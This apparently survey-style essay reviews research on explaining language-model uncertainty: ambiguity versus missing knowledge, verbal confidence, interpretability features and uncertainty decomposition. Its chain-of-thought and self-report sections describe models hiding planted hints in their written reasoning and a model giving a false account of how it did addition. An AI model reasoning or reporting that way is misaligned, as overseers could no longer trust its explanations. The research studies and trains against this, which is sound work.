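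*Why Don't You Know?* tests how well existing uncertainty measures work in such cases. It uses 539 sets of three matched questions. In each set, one question has a single correct answer, one has several (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one is too vague to answer without clarification. The researchers ran 16 measures on five models and scored how well each measure separated good responses from bad ones, with 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. For vague questions, a good response was to ask for clarification.

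| Measure | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of groups of answers with the same meaning | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Every measure did worse when uncertainty had a source besides missing knowledge. Questions with several correct answers raised the uncertainty scores, although the model might have learned all the answers. Vague questions lowered the scores, probably because the model used one interpretation and answered confidently. The model's stated confidence was the second-best of the 16 measures for questions with one answer and the worst for questions with several. Attributing every high score to missing knowledge would therefore often be wrong.

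### Reading the disagreement

Repeated answers to the same question contain more information than their entropy captures. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes asking a model who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some answers named Arthur Meighen, with a note that he took office in July, while others named Robert Borden, with a note that he served until July. The model had the relevant facts, and its answers differed because "in 1920" could mean before or after July.

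Nan and colleagues automated this kind of reading. They collect ten answers to a question and keep the question if the entropy of the answers is high. A second language model then reads the answers and classifies the cause of the uncertainty as an ambiguous question, missing knowledge or both. If knowledge is missing, it also names the missing fact. The prompt attributes the answers to a fictional person called Tom to discourage the second model from defending them as its own.

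The researchers checked the labels by clarifying the questions and asking the first model again. Its uncertainty dropped sharply on questions the second model had labelled ambiguous and changed little on those where the second model had attributed the uncertainty to missing knowledge. This is good evidence for a claim about the first model's behaviour, that clarifying the question makes its answers more consistent.

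The evidence for "missing knowledge" is weaker. One question was about the energy changes in a battery-powered flashlight. Five answers started correctly with chemical energy and five wrongly with electrical energy. The second model's explanation was that some answers were missing the fact that a battery stores chemical energy. But the five that started with chemical energy used that fact, so the first model had learned it and failed to apply it reliably. Reminding the model of the fact might help even if retraining it on the fact would not. The method also overlooks errors that the model repeats consistently, because answers that all agree have an entropy of zero. For example, Taparia and colleagues found that Gemma kept giving the same wrong title for Walter Matthau's first film.

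### Tracing doubt to conflicting evidence

Nan and colleagues infer the cause from the answers alone. The conflict-and-agreement method of Sun and colleagues also looks inside the model while it reads the evidence. (They call it CLUE, but it has nothing to do with the counterfactual method of that name.) It has three stages:

1. The model judges whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. The entropy of its probabilities for these three verdicts is the uncertainty score.
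2. The program looks for related passages in the claim and the two pieces of evidence. It uses the model's attention weights, which control how much the model draws on one token when it processes another. It takes these weights from the part of the final layer that matters most to the verdict, and groups tokens with strong links into pairs of passages. Another language model, GPT-4o, labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
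3. The three highest-scoring pairs go into a prompt that tells the model to explain how they affect its confidence. A stronger version also steers the model's attention towards these passages while it writes, by reducing the weight of all other tokens to a hundredth in 100 places in the network.

Sun and colleagues compared this with a plain prompt that asked the model to point out the passages behind its uncertainty. To test faithfulness, they inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input and measured how much the entropy changed, up or down. They also recorded whether the new explanation mentioned the inserted word. A faithful explanation should mention the words that change the entropy a lot more often than those that barely change it. The score is a correlation:

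r = [(m₁ − m₀) / s] × √[q(1 − q)]

where m₁ and m₀ are the average entropy changes for mentioned and unmentioned words, s is the standard deviation of all the changes and q is the share of words mentioned. A score of 1 would be perfect, and 0 means there is no relation.

With the plain prompt, the score was negative for all three models on both datasets, from −0.03 to −0.13, meaning the explanations were slightly less likely to mention a word that mattered than one that didn't. Supplying the passages raised the scores to between 0.01 and 0.09, and steering the model's attention raised them to between 0.02 and 0.10.

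This is an improvement, but even the best score is very low. A correlation of 0.10 means that whether a word is mentioned accounts for about 1% of the variation in entropy changes. If the explanations mention half of the inserted words, the average entropy change is only a fifth of a standard deviation larger for the mentioned words than for the others. Two of the six scores for the steered version were not statistically significant at the 1% level.

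The test's score could also be too high or too low. A striking word such as "allegedly" might both change the entropy and be a word that models tend to repeat, which would raise the score even if the stated reason was false. Because the test checks only whether the explanation mentions the word, an explanation also passes if it says the word caused doubt when the word reduced it. An explanation that correctly attributes the uncertainty to a conflict between the articles could fail because it doesn't mention an unimportant adverb that happened to change the entropy when inserted. A more direct test would edit one article to remove the conflict, then check whether the entropy falls.

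The method selects passages for their importance to the verdict, which may differ from their importance to the uncertainty. The model also doesn't follow its instructions closely, and its explanations covered at most 44% of the pairs they were supposed to discuss. Because the prompt asks only about agreements and conflicts, the model may attribute its uncertainty to a conflict when the real problem is that both articles leave something out. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't cover insufficient evidence or gaps in the model's knowledge. Human raters preferred the guided explanations to the plain ones, but this is evidence only that the explanations are plausible. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, concludes that no single measure of an explanation's quality is sufficient for every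 task.

### Whether the wording matches the confidence

A model has to express the right amount of doubt before it can explain that doubt. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call this faithful uncertainty. They argue that it is easier to achieve than eliminating errors, because the model's words have to match only its internal state, not the facts. If Gemma gives the same wrong film title every time, it can faithfully say that it is confident. They also argue that refusing to answer when in doubt discards too many correct answers. In their simulation of a model that is wrong 25% of the time, cutting the errors to 5% meant withholding 52% of its correct answers.

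Their measure compares two numbers for each statement the model makes. Its confidence is the share of repeated answers that don't contradict the statement. Its decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the statement on the basis of the wording alone, which another language model estimates. Then:

Faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

If two of ten repeated answers contradict a date, the model's confidence in it is 0.8. Stating the date without a hedge has a decisiveness close to 1 and a faithfulness of about 0.8, while saying "I'm 80% sure" has a faithfulness close to 1. Yona and colleagues give each level of confidence equal weight when they average the results, so that a model doesn't score well just because it is usually confident.

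Current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. Yona and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. That is correct for a model that always sounds certain, because if its confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the gap between its wording and its confidence averages 0.5. But by the same calculation, a model that hedged at random would score 0.67, and one that always said it was 50% sure would score 0.75. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't show that a model's wording follows its confidence at all. The scores should be reported with a check that the model hedges more when its answers vary more.

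Readers may also understand a hedge differently from how the model uses it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected 115 expressions of uncertainty from psychological research, with an average of 336 human ratings each. People put "toss-up" at 50% and "definite" at 99%. When Duan and colleagues used these values to interpret the hedges of two large models, the results predicted errors better than chance in seven of eight tests and worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics. Models often used words like "possible" when they were much less uncertain than a person using them would be.

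Duan and colleagues then learned a new value for each expression from how often the model was right when using that expression. This worked much better and needs only one answer per question. But it helps only a program that has the list of values, because a person who reads "possible" will still take it in the ordinary sense. The new values also reflect how often the model is right rather than how consistent its answers are, so they don't directly measure faithful uncertainty.

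### Whether a model can describe its own range of answers

A more informative reply would list the possible answers and the probability the model gives each. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can write such a summary. Its measure, SelfReflect, hides one word of a new answer and has a second model predict it, once given the summary and once given 50 sampled answers. If the summary contains the same information as the samples, the two sets of predictions should match. The score is the average distance between them, so lower is better.

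They compared four kinds of reply, here for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters (the scores are in thousandths):

| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 91 |
| A summary of all the possible answers | 94 |
| The same, after reasoning in writing | 96 |
| A summary of 20 answers the model had already given | 84 |

Asking the model to describe its range of answers gave worse results than taking an ordinary answer that ignored uncertainty. When the model reasoned in writing before summarizing its answers, for 36% of questions the summary mentioned several answers although the sampled answers all agreed. Ordinary answers made the opposite error. For 46% of questions, they gave only one answer although the samples contained several. Models trained specifically to reason did no better. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may have improved.

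Summarising sampled answers worked for all the larger models, about as well as using summaries written by people. But a model needs no special access to its own state to do this, because it only reads its answers, as the second model of Nan and colleagues or any outside observer could. The summary also describes the competing answers without explaining why the model is unsure between them.

### Whether written reasoning contains the real reasons

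Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text often contains doubts, such as "the question could also mean the fiscal year". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that nothing in the training justifies reading these doubts as the reasons for the model's uncertainty. Developers reward the reasoning if it leads to the right answer, and a model can reach the right answer without following the steps it wrote down.

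Researchers test this by planting a hint in the prompt, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the hint makes the model switch to B but its reasoning never mentions the professor, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint in 2025 and found that the models' reasoning disclosed the hint's use in well under 20% of cases. Reasoning models are more faithful than others but far from perfect, according to the overview in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

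*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that written reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to solve the task. A long calculation is an example, because later steps use the results of earlier ones. By contrast, a model may recall the answer to a trivia question at once and go on writing. The paper also describes research in which models kept reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. A passage that weighs two options may therefore come too late to affect the answer.

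Some of the missing information is already inside the model before it writes anything. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which simple classifiers used the model's internal state, before the reasoning began, to predict whether it would use a hint. They did as well as another language model that had read all of the reasoning. This is one reason to read uncertainty directly from internal states, as *U-Space* (2026) does.

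Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, connect faithfulness with uncertainty. They use a capable language model to work out which earlier steps logically support each step of the reasoning and the final answer. They then measure what the model's prediction of the answer actually depends on:

Unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

D₂ is how much the supporting steps change the prediction, and D₁ is how much the remaining steps change it further. Suppose an answer follows logically from step 3 alone. If showing the model step 3 changes its prediction by 0.9 bits, and then showing the other steps changes the prediction by another 0.1 bits, the unfaithfulness is 10%.

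To test the measure, Liu and colleagues told a model that an expert had endorsed a certain answer and instructed it not to mention this. The measured unfaithfulness of its answers rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder set. The measure responds to hidden influence, though the changes are small.

Across five models and three datasets, answers were more uncertain when the stated reasoning supported them less. The correlation between an answer's unfaithfulness and its entropy ranged from 0.33 to 0.80. The chain of reasoning as a whole showed no clear correlation, and unfaithfulness did not consistently indicate a wrong answer.

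This finding is a problem for anyone who wants to use a model's reasoning to explain its uncertainty, because the reasoning is least complete when the model is most unsure. But part of the correlation may be arithmetic. If the supporting steps already make the model nearly certain of its answer, the other steps can change the prediction only slightly, so D₁ will be small, whereas an uncertain prediction can change more. The result does not show that hidden influences cause the uncertainty, or that a more faithful chain would reduce it.

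### Training models to give better reasons

Supporters of this view can reply that models give poor reasons because developers have not trained them to give good ones. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, provide the best evidence for this. They give a model a question with a hint, then have a second model read the reasoning and predict what the first would have answered without the hint. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. If it is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to acknowledge the hint, and the researchers train it on the successful rewrites. They also penalise reasoning that attributes the answer to a hint that had no effect.

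After this training, the second model was much better at telling whether a hint had influenced an answer. Its score, which combines how often it detected a real influence with how often it avoided a false alarm, rose by about 35 points out of 100. Larger models were no more faithful before the training, but they gained more from it. A trained model can still follow the professor's opinion, but its explanation is more likely to mention that influence.

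The gains were much smaller outside this setting. The second model's accuracy rose by only 2 points when it had to predict answers to related questions with no planted hint. The training also did not carry over to hints that argued against an answer. The models may have learned to report a familiar kind of influence more than whatever influences them. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* also reports that in Chen and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training for correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon stopped.

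Liu and colleagues tried to train for faithfulness more generally, by rewarding models when their steps were predictable from the supporting steps alone. On the harder mathematics problems, the unfaithfulness of the whole chain was 22.1% after standard training, 21.8% with this reward, and 20.9% when they also removed steps that didn't contribute to the answer. On the easier problems, it was 19.8% after standard training and 18.3% with the best version of their method. But the model had started at 17.3% on those problems, so even the best version left it less faithful than before training. Accuracy did not fall, and Liu and colleagues call the improvements modest.

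Yona and colleagues point out that using a fixed set of examples to train a model to explain its uncertainty can teach it to say "I don't know" about facts it does know, because it doesn't know the same things as the model or person that produced the examples. The trained model might also learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, which would look like self-knowledge even if the model hadn't assessed what it knows.

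Hase and Potts's method avoids fixed examples by checking each explanation against what the model does. They applied it to reasons for answers, but it could be adapted to reasons for doubt. For example, a developer could reward a model for saying "the question is ambiguous" only if clarifying the question made its answers more consistent.

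## The view that an explanation must come from the model's own computation

US courts use a proprietary tool, COMPAS, to estimate whether people will be arrested again after release. The news organisation ProPublica approximated the tool's scores with a linear model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin argues that this doesn't follow in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can closely reproduce the scores of one that doesn't.

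Supporters of this view conclude that an explanation should come from the model's computation, not just match its behaviour. Rudin favours models simple enough for people to read. Other researchers study the internal states of large neural networks and test their explanations by changing those states and observing the output.

### Models that people can read

Rudin argues that an explanation can never match a black box perfectly, because an explanation that did could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and users can't tell which cases those are. She suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends". The same names would suit many explanations of uncertainty and drift, such as the surrogate trees that Bewley and colleagues build for neural networks.

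Maps that highlight the important parts of an image leave out even more. Rudin shows two such maps of one photograph, one marking the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute, and they look almost the same. If a model were unsure between two such classes, the maps would show which pixels mattered but not why the model was unsure.

Rudin's alternative includes scoring systems that fit on a card. One predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. It gives a point for having at least two prior arrests and another for being released between the ages of 18 and 24, for example, and takes one away for being released at 40 or over. The entropy in the last row follows directly from the risk:

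| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.53 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

The point for prior arrests raises the entropy from 0.84 to 1 bit for someone whose other points add up to 0, but lowers it from 0.84 to 0.53 bits for someone whose other points add up to 2. The risks follow a logistic curve, and every logistic regression behaves this way because its score is linear in the inputs but its entropy is not. No fixed list of weights can therefore explain the uncertainty for everyone, but anyone can use the card to calculate it exactly for one person.

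The card doesn't show how much data lies behind each score, so it leaves out epistemic uncertainty. Bayesian linear regression includes it. This model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, but its weights have probability distributions, as in a Bayesian neural network. If the features and the outcome are measured from their averages, the variance of a new outcome y is

Var(y) = σ² + Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢ dⱼ Cov(wᵢ, wⱼ)

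where dᵢ is the applicant's distance from the average on feature i and wᵢ is that feature's weight. The noise σ² is the aleatoric part and the double sum is the epistemic part. Suppose a bank predicts how many days late a borrower will pay. An applicant is 2 units above average in income and 3 in savings, the weights have variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of −1, and the noise is 10:

| Source | Calculation | Variance |
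|---|---|---|
| Noise | | 10 |
| Weight of income | 2² × 4 | 16 |
| Weight of savings | 3² × 1 | 9 |
| The two weights together | 2 × 2 × 3 × (−1) | −12 |
| Total | | 23 |

The last contribution is negative because people with high incomes usually have high savings, so the records determine the combined effect of the two better than either separate effect. Ten times as many similar records would shrink the epistemic part from 13 to about 1.3 and leave the noise at 10. Bley and colleagues calculate the same kind of grid from an ensemble, but this one needs no sample of networks and no choice of attribution method. The grid is exact only as a description of the model. If the true relation is curved, the errors may be much larger than the formula implies.

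In *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024) extend this kind of calculation to Gaussian processes, which can fit curves of almost any shape. They derive exact formulas for each feature's attribution and its uncertainty. The attributions explain the prediction rather than its variance, but the covariances between them would divide up the variance of the difference from a baseline prediction, as in the table. The attributions are integrated gradients along a straight line from the baseline. Butler and colleagues point out that a different path could give different attributions, so the exact formulas still depend on a choice of definition.

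Drift is also easy to trace in a linear model. Each feature contributes its weight times the change in its average, and these contributions add up to the total shift in the average prediction. When developers retrain the model, they can compare the old weights with the new ones. The weights still don't show why the inputs changed.

Rudin argues that readable models are as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests, though the usual objection is that they are less accurate. In data from Broward County, Florida, a three-rule model using age, sex and prior offences predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms she tried differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to interpret the results mattered more, because it led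 the team to correct mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. She concedes that readable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that companies can't easily profit from a model anyone can copy.

This is a strong argument for a loan or parole model, but a scoring system can't summarise a contract or write software. One compromise is to leave the language model as it is and use a readable model to monitor it. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this to detect answers that the supplied documents don't support. It selects a few of the language model's internal features and fits an additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. This detected unsupported answers better than more complex predictors. An analyst can see how much each feature contributed to a warning, but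 still needs to know what that feature represents.

### Recognising a name

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its internal state, which every layer of the network updates. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the state as a sum:

x ≈ b + Σ aⱼdⱼ

Here x is the state, b is a constant, each dⱼ is a fixed direction, and aⱼ is how strongly that direction is present. Training keeps almost all the aⱼ at zero, and the few active directions often correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers call these directions features, although they belong to the internal state and not to the input. To test what a feature does, researchers "steer" the model by adding a multiple of dⱼ to its state while it runs.

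Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for internal features that show whether Google's Gemma 2 models recognise a name. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature was active on unknown names of all four kinds, including an invented player, Wilson Brown, and an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

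Boosting the "unknown" feature in the chat model with 2 billion parameters made it refuse to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous player. Boosting a matching feature for known names made it invent facts about Wilson Brown. Part of the mechanism is that later parts of the network, which retrieve facts by attending to the name, attend to it less when the "unknown" feature is active.

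The effects were weaker in a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and in Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The boosts were also very large, about twice the size of the whole internal state. Boosts that large show that a direction can cause refusals, but not that it does so in ordinary use. Removing the direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, which is better evidence.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers replaced parts of the network with a more readable approximation containing 30 million internal features, and traced how these features influenced one another and the answer. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks the assistant something. Familiar names activate other features that suppress this group.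 The model therefore answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but responds with an apology when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

The same mechanism can explain a confident error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, which suppressed the refusal even though the model couldn't correctly name one of his papers. Inhibiting those features strongly enough made the model refuse. Attributing the answer to words in the question might have highlighted Karpathy's name, but it wouldn't have shown that the name suppressed the refusal by activating these features.

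Not every test supported this account. Boosting the "unknown name" features didn't make the model refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they publish are the successes. The readable approximation has gaps, and it relies on the model's attention patterns without explaining them. Rudin's objection to approximations therefore applies here too, although researchers can check the account by intervening in the original network.

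*HalluSAE* (2026) reports that some internal features are active when a model substitutes a wrong number and others when it substitutes a wrong name. A user could use this to decide which part of an answer to check.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some parts of a network change how confident a prediction is without changing the prediction. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes "entropy neurons" in the final layer that do this. The model ends by giving every possible token a score, and bigger gaps between the scores mean more confidence. Just before this step, the network rescales its internal state to a standard size. An entropy neuron adds to the state in directions that barely affect the scores. This makes the state larger, so the rescaling shrinks the parts that determine the scores, which narrows the gaps between them and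 lowers the model's confidence.

For example, scores of 4 and 2 for two tokens give probabilities of 88% and 12%. If an entropy neuron doubles the size of the state, rescaling halves the scores to 2 and 1. The same token is still more likely, but the probabilities become 73% and 27%, and the entropy rises from 0.53 to 0.84 bits.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron at its average value and measured how much the model's errors changed, then repeated the measurement while holding the rescaling constant. Holding it constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2, but it removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons, and most of it for some of them.

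They also showed the model passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat, which it can continue very confidently. One neuron reduced this confidence, and preventing its activation from rising above its earlier average cut the entropy by up to 70%. The neuron made correct predictions slightly worse but limited the damage from confident mistakes. The researchers traced its activity to attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between tokens) that detect repetition. They had therefore identified both a cause of the lower confidence and how it took effect. In most other situations, knowing that an entropy neuron is active doesn't show what activated it.

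Entropy neurons exist in several families of models with up to 7 billion parameters, though their effects vary. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether these neurons matter when a prompt contradicts what a model has learned, for example by stating that Paris is the capital of Italy. Neutralising 12 entropy neurons in a small model, Phi-1.5, changed whether the model followed the prompt or its own knowledge more often than neutralising almost any random set of 12 neurons did. Yet 99.5% of answers based on the model's own knowledge stayed that way. Among answers that matched neither source, 2.5% switched to the prompt's claim, compared with 0.3% for the random sets. The neurons have a detectable effect but explain very little of how the model handles conflicting information.

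### Checking self-reports against the computation

Researchers can also use internal states to check a model's reports about itself. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, then asked how it had got the answer. It said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. Its internal features showed two parallel processes. One estimated the sum as near 92, while the other used a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition separately. A model could likewise learn to write "I'm unsure because the question is ambiguous" by imitation, separately from whatever makes it unsure.

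Ferrando and colleagues' Gemma model was also unreliable when asked directly whether it was sure it knew a name, leaning towards "yes" even for unknown names. But boosting the "unknown" feature on familiar names made "yes" less likely, so the answer depends partly on the recognition mechanism.

Confidence stated as a number or category has a clearer basis in the model's computation. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters. The confidence it stated rose or fell when they steered its internal state at the line break just after its answer, but steering at the next token had no effect. They then took a question where the model was confident and replaced its state at this line break with the state from a question where it was unsure. The question and answer stayed the same, but the stated confidence fell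 by more than it did after swaps between two confident questions. The inserted states came from the model's ordinary operation, so this test avoids the problem of unnaturally large boosts.

When the model states its confidence, it therefore draws on an evaluation stored just after the answer. This evaluation contains information about the stated confidence that the answer's token probabilities don't. But when Kumaran and colleagues scrambled the answer and restored only the stored state, just part of the confidence returned, so that state is probably not the only route to the rating. They don't identify what lowered the evaluation, such as an unfamiliar name or an ambiguous question.

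A model can report a stored evaluation and still be overconfident. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the cause in two models with 3 billion parameters. They replaced wrong answers that the models had rated highly with correct ones, then looked for the mechanism in the cases where this made the model much less confident. That selection may limit how much overconfidence the mechanism explains. Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections between parts of each network eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high confidence ratings.

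Steering ten components reduced the Llama model's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 0.570 to 0.020. This improvement may be less useful than it looks, because the Brier score at that setting was 0.161. A model that was right 20% of the time and always stated 20% confidence would have a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16, but its ratings could not be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. A slightly weaker setting had a larger calibration error (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146).

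Yona and colleagues doubt that internal states contain enough information to separate right answers from wrong ones. Classifiers trained to detect falsehoods from these states often fail on new kinds of data. In the factual tests they reviewed, confidence measures typically scored between 0.70 and 0.85 at ranking right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. A feature that Ferrando and colleagues found for predicting errors scored 0.732. Yona and colleagues simulated a score of 0.71 and found that reducing errors to 5% meant withholding 52% of correct answers. Even at 0.85, the figure would be about 28%. An accurate account of a model's internal doubt can therefore reveal only a limited amount about its errors.

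### Comparing a model with its earlier version

When a developer updates a model and its behaviour changes, the same tools can help find what changed inside it. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared Llama and Mistral models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Earlier studies had found that post-training tends to make models overconfident, and entropy neurons were a plausible cause. But the two versions had largely the same entropy neurons, and Du and colleagues conclude that these neurons don't account for the difference in confidence. The overlap alone can't rule them out, because the same neurons could be more active in one version.

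They found clearer differences elsewhere. To find the direction that represents truth, they subtracted the average internal state for false statements from the average for true ones. This direction was very similar in the original model and the assistant, and the original model's direction also worked for steering the assistant. The direction for refusing harmful requests had changed, and the original model's version had only a limited effect on the assistant. Factual knowledge stayed in almost the same places. Copying internal states from the original model into the assistant nearly always worked, but the reverse often failed, which suggests that post-training kept the old representations and added new ones.

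If an assistant starts refusing more questions after an update, this kind of comparison could show whether its refusal mechanism has changed or its users are asking different things. The comparison requires access to the internals of both versions, which customers of a commercial model rarely have.

Changes in what users ask can also show up in the internal activity of an unchanged model. Ferrando and colleagues tested 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" features were active more often than usual and the "known" features less often. A developer could track these rates to see whether users are asking about more things the model hasn't learned. But the rates would not reflect new facts about familiar names. If a famous player changes teams, the "known" features will still activate on the player's name, and the model may confidently give the old team.

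## Whether uncertainty estimates are sound enough to be explained

Suppose a bank's model makes an uncertain prediction about a gig worker, and an attribution assigns most of the epistemic uncertainty to the type of work. The bank might then collect more records of gig workers. This could be a mistake even if the attribution matches the uncertainty score exactly, because the score may not measure how much the model would learn from more records. Many researchers doubt that it does, and some doubt that uncertainty divides neatly into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

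### A bank with no records

Wimmer and colleagues test the usual entropy formulas on a model that has no data. An example is a bank that, on its first day, considers every chance of repayment from 0% to 100% equally likely. Its borrowers might always repay, in which case all its uncertainty would come from ignorance. But the formulas classify 0.72 bits of that uncertainty as aleatoric (due to noise) and only 0.28 bits as epistemic (due to ignorance). The aleatoric figure is the average entropy over all the chances the bank considers possible, and many of those are near 50%, where entropy is high. As a result, the figure includes the bank's ignorance about how noisy repayment is.

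The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 1 bit if the bank believes the borrowers either all repay or all default. This bank knows more than the first one, yet its epistemic score is higher. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the formula measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. They also object that equally wide ranges of belief get different scores. For example, the epistemic part is 0.04 bits if the chance of repayment lies between 30% and 70%, but 0.07 bits if it lies between 0% and 40%.

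*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) splits the variance instead and reports that this avoids such problems. The split does give the two ranges the same epistemic score, 0.013. But for the bank with no records, 0.167 of the total variance of 0.25 is aleatoric, so the split still attributes two-thirds of that bank's uncertainty to noise.

A more general objection applies to treating total uncertainty as the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Before a model has seen any data, its total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both use the same scale, the aleatoric part must then be zero, even if the outcomes are noisy. Wimmer and colleagues argue that subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty gives at best a lower bound on the true noise.

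They also trained image classifiers on growing shares of two datasets, from 1% to 100%. The amount of noise in the data didn't change, but the aleatoric estimate fell in three of four cases. A developer who believed the early estimates would have decided not to collect data that would have helped.

Others defend the distinction. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) quotes Yusuf Sale and colleagues, who blame the failures on particular mathematical frameworks. The paper itself derives the usual measures from the choice of a model and a loss function. This derivation also produces a third term, the gap between the model's beliefs and reality, which nobody can calculate from the model's predictions alone. The gap can be large even when the other two terms are small.

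### More data or different data

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this definition and the entropy formula can contradict each other. Suppose a bank has lent only to salaried people, who each have a 50% chance of repaying. Gig workers either all repay or all default, and the bank doesn't know which. Its uncertainty about a gig worker is 1 bit, and the formula classifies all of it as epistemic because knowing which is true would remove it. One record of a gig worker would remove this uncertainty, but a million more records of salaried people would leave it at 1 bit.

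A single epistemic score can't show whether to collect more of the same data or different data. The difference matters even if the usual data contain a few relevant cases. If one new applicant in 10,000 is a gig worker, the bank will wait for about 10,000 applications before it learns anything about gig workers.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that how far uncertainty can fall depends on how the data are gathered and how the model learns from them. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only with the inputs the model has, and *JUCAL* notes that measuring additional features can reduce it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes a similar point about the coin toss, the usual example of pure chance, which someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict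 better than chance.

Young also doubts that ensembles measure epistemic uncertainty. In a noisier version of the example, gig workers repay either 90% or 10% of the time. In an ensemble that represented this properly, half the members would predict 90% and half would predict 10%, giving an epistemic uncertainty of 0.53 bits. But 50% is the safest prediction, so training drives every member towards it. In an experiment with eight small networks, the epistemic estimate fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.53, so there would be no point in explaining the final estimate.

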